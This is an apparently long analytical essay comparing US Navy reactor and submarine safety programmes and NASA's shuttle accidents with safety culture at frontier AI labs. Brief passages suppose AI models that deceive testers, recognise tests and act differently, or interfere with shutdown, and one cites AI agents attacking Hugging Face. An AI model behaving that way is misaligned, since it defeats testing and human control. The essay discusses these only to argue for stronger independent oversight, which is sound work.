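Rochlin and colleagues also called the Navy a "can-do" organization, visibly reluctant to admit that a ship wasn't ready until the situation was already very dangerous. A sailor who would stop a single landing without hesitation might still go along with sending an unready ship to sea. Labs may have the same problem. An engineer who feels free to report a bad test result may find it much harder to say that the release schedule is too fast, especially if she thinks the mission depends on that schedule.

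### How Naval Reactors selects and checks its people

The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, is probably the closest thing to a long trial of careful staff selection and strong values in a dangerous technical field. Admiral Hyman Rickover set it up in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. In October 2003, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, his third successor, Admiral Frank Bowman, told Congress that he was responsible for 103 reactors and that the Navy's nuclear ships had travelled more than 128 million miles without a reactor accident (*Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*). He was praising his own programme, but a serious reactor accident would have been hard to hide for fifty years.

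Rickover personally selected everyone on his headquarters staff and every naval officer who entered the programme, and Bowman still did so in 2003. New headquarters staff took a several-month introductory course and spent two weeks at a working training reactor. They then studied nuclear engineering for six months and watched work at a shipyard for three weeks. Many stayed for their whole careers, and the managers who reported to Bowman averaged more than 25 years in the programme. This is clan control as Ouchi described it, with few people, careful selection and a long time to learn the traditions.

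Bowman also said that safety was everyone's responsibility, much as Musk later did about xAI. He thought it a worthwhile goal for an organization not to need specialists who monitor managers and remind them to do what's right. But his headquarters of about 380 people included a separate section for reactor safety analysis. One of its jobs was to check independently that everyone else was not starting to accept threats to safety as normal.

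Naval Reactors had many other controls as well:

- Crews follow detailed written procedures to the letter, although Bowman said they should not do so blindly.
- Auditors who are independent of the crews check their training and their work almost continuously.
- Representatives at shipyards, laboratories and major suppliers report to headquarters, so a local manager cannot control what the director hears.
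- Headquarters records each decision in writing, with the agreement or dissent of everyone there who has a stake in it.
- The director receives a copy of every recommended action before it goes out, a practice that Rickover began in 1949.

When people disagreed, Bowman's staff had to present both sides to him directly, and he said he gave the minority opinion the same weight as the majority's. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which studied the programme, noted that if nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to examine it critically themselves. This is more demanding than welcoming dissent, because managers have extra work when nobody objects. It would suit a lab where everyone has read the same papers, though managers who share their staff's blind spot may miss the same problems.

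Naval Reactors selected its staff very carefully, yet Rickover checked them more than other programmes checked theirs. We would expect him to have checked them less if belief were mainly a substitute for controls. He may have gone further than necessary, and nobody has run the programme without the audits to find out. Still, Naval Reactors is probably the best example of a successful safety culture, and it doesn't show that an organization can do without controls.

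### A director who is hard to remove

Rickover's authority depended partly on his personality and his connections in Congress, so his retirement in 1982 put the arrangement at risk. President Reagan preserved it through Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982), which puts one director in charge of two organizations, one in the Department of the Navy and one in the Department of Energy. The director must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion and serves for eight years. The director reports to the head of the Navy's uniformed service and, through an assistant secretary, to the Secretary of Energy, but has direct access to the Secretaries of the Navy and Energy.

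The Secretaries can end the director's term early only if both agree. A Navy Secretary who wants submarines sooner therefore can't act alone to replace a director who refuses to approve them. Caputo proposed similar protection for safety staff at OpenAI. A lab could require both its chief executive and a separate board committee to approve any dismissal of its head of safety.

In December 2025, Congress added a section to the U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), that keeps the order's provisions in force until another law changes them. By contrast, Anthropic's pledge to stop training was part of its own policy, and the company removed the pledge without needing outside permission.

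Naval Reactors largely regulates itself, because its director oversees the design and operation of the reactors and also sets and enforces their safety standards. This supports the case for self-governance, and an AI lab might cite it as a precedent. But the director is a public official who owns no shares in a submarine company, and his term is long enough to outlast most of the politicians who might pressure him. He also told Congress that his programme asks for more time or money when it needs it. An AI company may have nobody to ask for either when a competitor is about to release a stronger model.

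### SUBSAFE

Naval Reactors is responsible for the reactor, but a submarine can also be lost to flooding. On 10 April 1963 the USS Thresher, then among the most advanced submarines in the world, sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Within two months, the Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE.

*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave the same congressional committee the Navy's account of the accident. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last shipyard visit, workers used a new ultrasonic method to test as many joints as they could without delaying the ship, which came to 145. Of those, 14% were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 joints on the whole submarine were too. The Navy thinks at least one failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then caused short circuits, the reactor shut down,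 and ice blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks and brought the submarine to the surface.

Everyone who worked on the submarine Thresher had good reason to want it to be safe, and 17 of the people who died were civilians. Tests of some of its joints had also shown signs of a problem, but no rule required the submarine to stay in port until workers had tested the rest.

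SUBSAFE covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to return to the surface if water gets in. Within that scope, the Navy requires what it calls objective quality evidence, such as test results, weld records and the signature of the person who did each job. Sullivan said that without this evidence the Navy has no basis for certifying a submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". A welder's devotion to the crew's safety may well improve his work, but it does not count as evidence under this rule.

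Before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea, its programme manager presents the evidence to a certifying official. A technical authority, which sets the standards, and a separate safety office must both agree. Each of the three can stop the process until the others resolve its concern. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but can't lower a technical standard to save time. Auditors inspect a sample of the work on each submarine, and also audit the shipyards and the Navy's own headquarters.

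The Navy also works hard to make staff believe in the danger. Every year, they watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, with a reminder that people were dying as it happened. Designers and senior managers often join a new submarine's sea trials. SUBSAFE thus tries to make people feel the danger personally, but still requires their signatures. Managers at an AI lab whose staff are already worried could skip some of the emotional training, but they would still need to collect the signatures.

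The Navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about thirteen more in the forty years before Sullivan's testimony. It lost one, the USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and did not have SUBSAFE certification. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs SUBSAFE, still reports that no certified submarine has sunk.

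Comparing SUBSAFE's record with the earlier rate probably exaggerates what the program achieved, because many of the earlier submarines were primitive. From the end of the Second World War to the loss of Thresher, about eighteen years, the Navy lost only three submarines, including Thresher. At that rate, it would have lost six or seven over the next forty years, but it lost one. The difference is still large, though better designs and more experienced crews must explain part of it.

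A good safety record can also weaken the controls that helped produce it. By the mid-1980s, the Navy's SUBSAFE programme had gone about twenty years without losing a certified submarine. Navy auditors and a group of senior engineers reviewed the programme at that time and found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. Audits by the independent safety office, which the Navy had set up in 1985, helped reveal the problem. People who become complacent gradually are not well placed to notice it, so staff at an AI lab might not correct the same problem without auditors.

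### The comparison with NASA

The Columbia board compared NASA with both of the Navy's submarine programmes. NASA's engineers presumably cared about astronauts as much as the Navy's cared about sailors, so the comparison helps separate the effects of concern from those of organization. The board found that NASA and the Navy both had clear written requirements, but that NASA granted exceptions more easily. The Navy also had a separate organization to verify compliance, and it systematically trained its people on past accidents. Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 people about NASA's Challenger disaster.

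The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to be responsible for the requirements and decide on every exception to them. The authority would get its money directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. SpaceNews reported that the board's chairman, retired admiral Harold Gehman, wanted safety to depend on an institutional process rather than on managers stepping in once schedule pressure returned.

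NASA had begun studying the Navy's SUBSAFE program in August 2002, and NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) appeared six weeks before Columbia broke up. Studying an effective system therefore offers little protection until the organization changes how it makes decisions. Labs should probably expect little credit for publishing reports on the lessons of nuclear safety.

The comparison has an obvious weakness because the board examined NASA just after an accident and the Navy after decades without a comparable one, and it is easy to find fault with an organization that has just failed. NASA was also flying a small number of experimental vehicles into space, which may be harder to do safely than operating submarines.

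### When the Navy's people cheated

The Navy has also had failures, several among people it had carefully selected. In 2007, during an examination near the end of a deployment, it discovered that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped daily checks of the reactor's cooling water for at least a month and falsified the records. The Navy removed the captain and said that the reactor had remained safe.

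In 2014 the Navy announced that instructors at its nuclear training site near Charleston, South Carolina, had been cheating on a qualification exam. Investigators traced the cheating back to 2007, and the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors from the nuclear programme. The Navy learned of the cheating when a sailor who was offered the answers refused them and told his superiors. Audits had missed it for about seven years, so in this case one person's integrity worked better than the formal controls, although many others in the programme had kept quiet.

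The most serious case involved a supplier. From 1985 to 2017, Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified the results of strength and toughness tests on at least 240 batches of steel cast there for submarine hulls. She reportedly thought it was stupid that the Navy required some tests at −100°F. The metallurgist due to replace her noticed the suspicious figures, and she pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021. Prosecutors did not claim that any hull had failed, but the Navy had to spend extra on monitoring and maintenance.

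Thomas apparently did not enrich herself, and may well have believed that the steel was good enough. A safety researcher could reason the same way about a test she considers badly designed, particularly if she knows more about models than the people who wrote the rule. The false results went into the kind of records that SUBSAFE relies on as objective evidence. An auditor who repeated some of the measurements, as the independent teams did in Gujarat, might have caught her sooner.

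People can also fail to use the authority they have. In February 2001 the crew of the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced rapidly to impress civilian guests and hit a Japanese training ship, killing nine people. According to a newsletter article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2003), the sonar operator and a technician did not question their captain's actions, although their jobs required them to. The article describes a culture that went from high to low reliability within hours. The difference from the carrier deck may be that carrier sailors practise stopping flights and see each other praised for it, whereas a junior sailor on a submarine seldom gets to contradict the captain in front of visitors.

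### Perrow, Sagan and Leveson

Critics doubt that organizations can be as reliable as these studies suggest. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable, however careful people are, in systems where parts interact in unexpected ways and problems spread too fast to stop.

Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found many more close calls than he had expected. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm was linked to other airfields, and faulty wiring at one in Wisconsin triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. This example counts against controls as well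 as culture, because the alarm was a safety device. Sagan also warned that strong loyalty can encourage people to hide mistakes to protect their organization. At an AI lab, devoted employees might be more likely to do this than indifferent ones.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that reliability and safety are different. A crew that carries out a bad procedure perfectly every time is reliable but unsafe. A lab could likewise run every required test without error and still release a model that has learned to recognise the tests. Leveson also thinks people underestimate how much a system's design contributes to its record. Rochlin and colleagues noted that air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart under fixed, deliberately cautious rules, which gives everyone time to correct a mistake. However, Leveson admires SUBSAFE and gave it a chapter in *Engineering a Safer World*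 as an example of a successful safety programme.

The Berkeley studies also have a methodological problem. The researchers selected organizations that already had good records, so they couldn't say how many others had the same habits and still had accidents. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original research covered parts of larger organizations, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole. Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, observed that safety culture had become a common explanation for accidents and a common recommendation for preventing them. Culture can't explain a good record if people inferred the good culture from that record.

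### Submarines are easier to understand than AI

Engineers can count a submarine's pipe joints, test them with ultrasound and calculate the depth at which the hull will collapse. No test of whether a model will deceive its users is as precise. The Navy also learned many of its rules from accidents. Rochlin and colleagues described its flight manuals as a book of historical errors, and the Navy created SUBSAFE after an accident killed 129 people. If the accident that AI labs fear most could kill everyone, they have to write the rules to prevent it before it happens.

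*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people make too much of this difference. It says that AI is not so new that traditional ideas about safety don't apply, and it lists familiar hazards such as constant rush, bad incentives and symbolic compliance. It also accuses people who worry about AI causing human extinction of ignoring the lessons of safety science. The paper rejects that worry altogether, which goes further than its evidence about past accidents can support. Its complaint is still worth taking seriously, because someone who spends her days thinking about superhuman deception may find it hard to care whether a former contractor still has a password.

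Some controls also work without a full understanding of the danger. The Navy doesn't know exactly why Thresher sank, and *Declassify the Thresher Data* (Bryant, 2018) argues that major flooding was probably not the underlying cause. If this is right, part of the official explanation behind SUBSAFE is wrong. But a submarine that can return to the surface more reliably is safer whatever goes wrong first. A lab could practise withdrawing a model and shutting down its copies within minutes, without knowing why it might need to. This would help less if the model could interfere with the shutdown.

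The Navy also had a less careful rival for most of this period. In 1961 the reactor cooling system failed on the Soviet submarine K-19, and eight sailors died of radiation poisoning within weeks. The American programme kept its standards throughout the Cold War, so competition doesn't always weaken controls. However, a Soviet reactor accident mainly endangered the Soviet Union, and the Navy could not have prevented one by building its own reactors faster. An AI lab that thinks a rival's accident could kill everyone has a stronger reason to hurry.

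Rules for AI may also become outdated faster, because a lab may replace its best model within months, whereas a class of submarine can stay in service for fifty years. *Organizing for Reliability* describes an artillery drill in which one soldier stood apart from the gun and did nothing. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the First World War recognised that the soldier was standing where someone used to hold the horses. An outdated safety test might do more harm than an idle soldier.

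Bowman said that one question his staff ask about every problem is whether it falls within their design, test and operational experience. Problems with a new frontier model will often fall outside a lab's experience, so the lab has to rely on its researchers' judgement more than the Navy relies on its engineers'. But those researchers, however worried they are, have had much less chance to learn when their judgement is wrong than the Navy's engineers, who have been learning this from real reactors for decades.

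## Challenger and Columbia: how safety-minded engineers came to accept danger

NASA lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts to faults that its engineers had known about for years. In January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of Challenger's booster rockets. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam punched a hole in Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up when it re-entered the atmosphere two weeks later. Most of the people who approved these flights were engineers who knew that a serious mistake could kill the crew. If their mistakes were honest, the accidents are a good test of whether sincere concern is enough to catch them.

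The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger accident for about ten years. She called the process behind it the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known departure from the design or the rules because nothing bad has come of it yet.

### How damage to the seals became acceptable

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments, and the design did not allow for any erosion of these rings. Hot gas first eroded one on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes how she reconstructed NASA's decisions from its records and found the same five steps repeating, launch after launch:

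1. Engineers found damage after a flight and treated it as a sign of possible danger.
2. They formally recorded the problem.
3. They analysed the damage.
4. They formally accepted the remaining risk.
5. The shuttle flew again and came back.

Each acceptance became a precedent, so engineers who found slightly more erosion could compare it with the amount they had already accepted instead of with a design that allowed none. Suppose an AI lab releases a model that deceives its testers in 1% of trials, and allows each new model a deception rate up to 1.5 times that of the last. After six more releases, the limit would be about 11%. A researcher who joined after the fifth would think that about 8% was normal.

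The evidence on the O-rings was also confusing at the time. Engineers sometimes made a repair after damage on one flight and then saw no damage for several flights, so the repair seemed to have worked. Some damage seemed to come from circumstances unlikely to recur. When damage became frequent, people got used to it. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that on the joints "we were just eroding O-rings," and that he had spent far more time on the parachutes because a booster whose parachute failed sank, which was expensive.

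NASA reviewed every launch at four levels. At the lowest, engineers could argue all day over thick packs of charts, but the top-level review covered only two pages in ten minutes. In 1985, after extensive damage on one flight, NASA put a launch constraint on the boosters, which meant they needed an extra review before they could fly. The booster project's manager then signed a waiver before each of that year's remaining flights, although NASA had not fixed the booster joint.

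### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature to drop to 22°F overnight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings and stop them sealing the joints in time. Thiokol advised NASA not to launch, the first time it had ever done so. In a telephone conference, 34 people in three places discussed the advice.

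Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes how the engineers' argument against launching failed. Thiokol's engineers faxed over the same data they had previously used to support launches. Gas had also got past an O-ring on a 75°F day, which seemed to undermine the link between cold and leaks. When NASA challenged them, the Thiokol team in Utah asked for a private break, during which senior managers reversed the recommendation without seeking their engineers' agreement. One of the managers had been urged to take off his engineering hat and put on his management one. Challenger launched the next morning and broke apart after 73 seconds.

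The engineers were right, but they argued from only part of the evidence. *The Cause of the Accident*, from the presidential inquiry known as the Rogers Commission, reports that four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had shown heat damage to the O-rings, as had every colder launch. The statistician Edward Tufte thought that presenting all the data would probably have changed the decision to launch, though Aerossurance says it is unclear how much of the data had been compiled. The engineers' worry was valuable because it made them speak up, but they had only a few hours to make their case. A reviewer whose job was to look for patterns in the damage might have produced the full comparison months earlier.

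One engineer later told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but that he was "not of that grade structure or anything". By contrast, even the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck could stop a landing.

### Mistake or misconduct?

After about a year of studying the Challenger accident, Vaughan discovered that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own rules. The Rogers Commission's *Report to the President* (1986) had left many readers with the impression that the managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule, and Vaughan started with this view too. She studied organizational misconduct, and chose Challenger because the managers appeared to have broken their rules.

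The commissioners were angry that a manager had waived the launch constraint, because they thought this meant he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review. The commissioners were also shocked to find "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. NASA's procedures required engineers to decide before each launch whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

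The strongest evidence for her view is that engineers and managers had agreed to accept erosion. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the earlier assessments that accepted it. The Commission missed this partly because it called only seven of the fifteen working engineers on the telephone conference to testify, and all seven had opposed the launch. NASA also delayed launches often. It had already delayed Challenger three times, and the engineers who objected that night had once obtained a two-month delay. Managers who cared only about the schedule would probably not have agreed to that delay.

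Vaughan argues that the schedule mattered without anyone having to decide to put it first. In her account, years of tight budgets and deadlines had made compromises between cost, schedule and safety seem like ordinary engineering to everyone involved.

Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who objected most strongly to the launch, told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because although Vaughan's account explains the years of gradual acceptance very well, Thiokol's reversal is harder to see as a purely honest mistake. Its managers had just heard their own engineers' warning. Some critics suspected that the managers were worried about winning a new booster contract.

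The disagreement matters for AI companies because it affects whether hiring people who care more about safety would help. It might have helped at NASA if managers knowingly risked lives to keep to the launch schedule. But if Vaughan is mostly right, it would have made little difference, because NASA and Thiokol already employed such people and they had accepted the erosion too.

### One in a hundred

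The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. He reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

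Estimates of the risk of main engine failure also varied with who was estimating. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. NASA's management claimed 1 in 100,000, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The manufacturer's engineers were far more optimistic than the consultant, as we would expect from the experiments on self-interested judgement.

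Engineers who thought that one flight in a hundred would kill the crew kept preparing flights. Some may have thought this risk acceptable for an experimental vehicle whose astronauts had volunteered, as test pilots do. People can believe that something is dangerous without believing that it must stop. A lab employee who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may likewise keep working, and we couldn't tell from her estimate which test result would make her refuse.

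Feynman also objected to NASA's reasoning about the O-rings. In an experiment, a ring failed only when cut three times as deep as the erosion seen on an earlier flight, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks one-third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge is still standing, but its designers didn't expect any crack, so they don't understand what is happening and can't assume the next crack will be as small.

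### What 24 safe returns could show

Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times in 57 months without losing a crew. If the chance of losing a shuttle is *p* on every flight, the chance of 24 safe returns is (1 − *p*)²⁴. For *p* = 1 in 100, this is

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79.

| True chance of losing the shuttle on each flight | Chance of 24 safe returns |
|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% |
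| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

The record was therefore almost as likely if the engineers were right as if the managers were. Suppose someone thought at first that the two estimates were equally plausible. After 24 safe returns, she should put the chance that the managers were right at

0.9998 / (0.9998 + 0.7857) ≈ 56%,

which is hardly more than before. NASA would have needed 299 safe flights in a row before such a record became less than 5% likely at a risk of 1 in 100. At nine flights a year, as in 1985, that would have taken 33 years.

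This calculation favors NASA because it counts a flight that returned with a damaged O-ring as a complete success. It also assumes that every flight is equally risky, but the 25th launch took place in unusually cold weather. A lab that had released 24 models without a catastrophe would likewise have limited evidence that the next one was safe, especially if each model were more capable than the last.

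### Foam

The shuttle's large external fuel tank was coated with insulating foam. Its specification prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew, but foam damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles on the first flight, in 1981. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with clear enough pictures to check. NASA knew of seven times when foam had come off the left bipod ramp, a thick wedge of foam near the front of the tank, including the time it fatally damaged Columbia.

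The shuttle kept returning, so people at NASA inferred that foam could not bring it down. Engineers had always expected to replace some tiles after each flight, and they treated the damage as a maintenance job. A few days after the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam and told reporters "We were comfortable with it" to explain why he doubted that foam was the cause.

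NASA flew 87 missions between the two accidents without losing a crew. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of that was 42%. The shuttle program flew 135 missions in all and lost two crews, a slightly worse rate than the engineers had estimated. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan notes that engineers wrote many worried memos about the O-rings before Challenger, but that nobody seems to have left a similar trail about the foam before Columbia, although NASA had seen foam come off for more than twenty years. Normalization can therefore stop people from worrying about a risk, as well as lead worried people to accept it, and newcomers may never start worrying. This is a problem for anyone relying on staff belief, because lab staff who were frightened by their first powerful model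 might find the tenth one routine.

Some engineers did worry during Columbia's last flight. Film showed a large piece of foam hitting the left wing about 82 seconds after launch, and they wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The Board counted three requests for pictures. The head of the mission's management team could not find anyone who would state a formal requirement for the pictures, and NASA withdrew the request. Managers wanted the engineers to show that the damage was bad before asking for pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to find out. The Board thought NASA might have been able to rescue the crew with another shuttle if it had understood the damage early enough.

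According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's safety staff stayed silent and so could not provide the checks and balances that were their job. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission had recommended an independent safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. NASA created the office, but each of its centres kept its own safety organization, funded by the programmes it was supposed to check. NASA also hired more safety staff but later cut them to save money, and the long run of safe flights made the cuts easier to justify.

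After Columbia, everyone at NASA was presumably worried again, but the Board didn't think this would last. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick quotes its report as having no confidence that NASA could fly the shuttle safely for more than a few years "based solely on renewed post-accident vigilance". The Board came close to saying that staff belief can't replace formal controls, though it was judging an organization that had already failed twice.

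The Board also told NASA's leaders to change the agency's culture, but Vaughan found that they didn't know how. They asked companies to bid for the work, at first with a deadline of about three weeks, and wanted data showing cultural change within six months. An organization may find it much harder to restore its staff's concern about safety than to obtain a missing signature on a form.

Vaughan's account of Columbia is not fully independent of the Board's. She explains in *NASA Revisited* that she testified before the Board, then joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report. The two accounts agree closely, but their agreement adds less support than it would if they were independent.

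### Why NASA's controls didn't help

NASA had four levels of review, launch constraints, a list of critical parts, safety offices and an outside safety panel, but these did not stop either shuttle from flying. Someone who favors relying on staff belief could fairly argue that the accidents are as much evidence against formal controls as against belief.

Feynman found that NASA's standards had not slipped in one area, the checking of the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would. The group had found errors only about six times, and each time NASA took the error very seriously and investigated how it had arisen. The table compares these checks with those on the O-rings and the foam.

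| | O-rings | Foam | Flight software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the checkers do their own analysis? | No, senior reviewers relied on the project's engineers | No, safety staff had little capacity to run tests | Yes, a separate group ran its own tests |
| What could stop a flight? | A launch constraint, which the project's own manager could waive | The mission's managers decided, and safety staff stayed silent | NASA judged safety only by the results of the tests |
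| Who had to prove their case? | By the last night, the engineers who wanted to wait | The engineers who wanted pictures | The developers, whose software had to pass |

Independent reviewers seem to need their own way of finding problems, as well as a separate office. NASA's outside safety panel was independent, but it visited infrequently and usually heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already called it serious, so even brave members might not have known what to ask about. The software checkers ran the programs themselves, so they could find faults that the developers hadn't noticed.

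Authority to stop a flight does little if the person responsible for the schedule can waive it. The launch constraint was nominally a stop rule, but in practice it only required a written waiver before flying. It might have worked if each waiver had needed the signature of someone outside the booster project who was free to refuse.

The burden of proof may matter most when the evidence is weak, as it usually is with a new danger. Thiokol's engineers could not prove that the joint would fail in the cold, and NASA could not prove that it would hold. If the shuttle stays on the ground when its safety is uncertain, engineers can stop a launch without the perfect chart they would otherwise need.

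The comparison with software is a little unfair to the rest of NASA, because programmers can run the same program thousands of times on the ground, but NASA could not repeat a launch on a freezing morning. AI models can also be tested many times, although a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Good results also put the software checks at risk. Managers had recently suggested cutting them because they were expensive and the shuttle had been flying for years. Feynman thought NASA should resist this.

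### The concept applied to AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that frontier labs are prone to the same drift. To their knowledge, this is the first sustained attempt to apply the idea to such labs. They draw four causes of drift from Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organizational structures that keep information from the people who need it, and declining outside oversight. They think all four are already present at the labs, and cite the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

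Boeing's case shows how outside oversight can weaken. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf, and after decades of mostly successful cooperation, the regulator had come to trust the company instead of checking it. Barkett and colleagues say that labs that write, run and enforce their own safety policies are in a similar position.

Their evidence that labs are drifting is thin, as they admit. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have revised their policies, but both could also happen at a company that was learning from experience. "Consistency is not proof," they write. They suggest using the dates of policy changes to check whether companies change their rules after new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or relax them after a competitor's move, which would suggest drift. All three of their cases are disasters, so the cases can't show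 how often this kind of drift ends in disaster.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that people in AI safety are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, but argue that awareness is not enough while the organizational pressures remain. They concede that this is easier to assert than to verify. Columbia gives their argument some support. Vaughan's book on Challenger came out in 1996 and drew a great deal of press attention. NASA engineers wrote to tell her she was right, but she heard nothing from the agency's officials, and seven years later NASA repeated the pattern she had described.

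AI labs also cannot write specifications for a large model that are as exact as those NASA had for the shuttle. The shuttle's designers had said that O-rings should not erode and that the tank should not shed dangerous debris, so anyone who read the specifications could see a departure from them. Without equally exact specifications, people may simply come to expect strange behaviour from AI models. A lab could partly make up for this by writing down, before it tests a model, which results would stop a release. It could then compare every later model with that document instead of with the previous model, and have someone outside the project approve any change to the document.

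## What laboratory staff say they believe

Nobody appears to have published a proper survey asking frontier lab staff how dangerous they think AI is. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites the nearest substitute, a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. The survey covered the whole field, so it can't show whether lab staff are more or less worried than other researchers.

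The rest of the evidence is a few public posts, some guesses by insiders and one open letter. They provide little basis for judging whether belief in AI risk is widespread at the labs, especially among decision-makers.

### Two team leaders at Anthropic

At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In September 2026 he posted that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance of everyone dying within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. He was agreeing with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company.

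Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted a similar message in a personal capacity. He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior employees worry about this more than junior ones do. In his account, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors stop the companies from giving it up.

These statements are unusually frank, and neither man had an obvious commercial reason to make them. But Hubinger didn't say how many of his colleagues "we" included. Both men run safety teams, so they probably spend most of their time with people who chose to work on safety, and could easily overestimate how worried everyone else is.

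If Marks is right about seniority, the people with the most power at Anthropic are the most worried, which strengthens the case for relying on staff belief. The pattern has at least two possible explanations. People may become more worried as they rise and learn more, in which case today's newcomers should eventually be as worried as their managers. Or Anthropic's early employees may mostly have come from the AI safety community and now hold the senior jobs, in which case the company will probably become less worried as they leave.

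Junior staff matter too, because a worried chief executive won't necessarily notice a newcomer's careless mistake.

### Mixed beliefs at OpenAI

By contrast, Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2022 that most of the company's employees had not joined mainly to reduce existential risk from AI. This was his impression, and the company has changed a great deal since. It had only 375 employees in February 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*.

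More recently, leogao, the OpenAI employee who commented on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, guessed that the vast majority of people at OpenAI did not take extinction from AI seriously. Leogao added that probably a majority did not even take AGI seriously, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Another commenter found this insane, since the heads of the labs keep telling the public that AI could cause human extinction. Leogao thought it was normal because most people see their job as just a job, and the average Amazon employee probably has no strong opinion about the future of delivery drones.

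According to leogao, colleagues who wanted to justify their work often said that somebody else would do it if they didn't. Many senior people seemed to care less about money than about achieving something great or simply writing code. That might make them hard to bribe, but not necessarily careful.

Coxon, who had worked at both companies, made much the same comparison in 2026. He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are caught in a race. All three accounts come from people who think a lot about the danger and may have high standards for what counts as taking it seriously. Still, the accounts span four years and agree, so OpenAI probably doesn't meet the first condition, at least among its ordinary staff. There is even less evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

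### The July 2026 letter

The broadest evidence is an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (reproduced by Mowshowitz on thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The signatories, employees of frontier AI companies, warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the systems it produced. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that time (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

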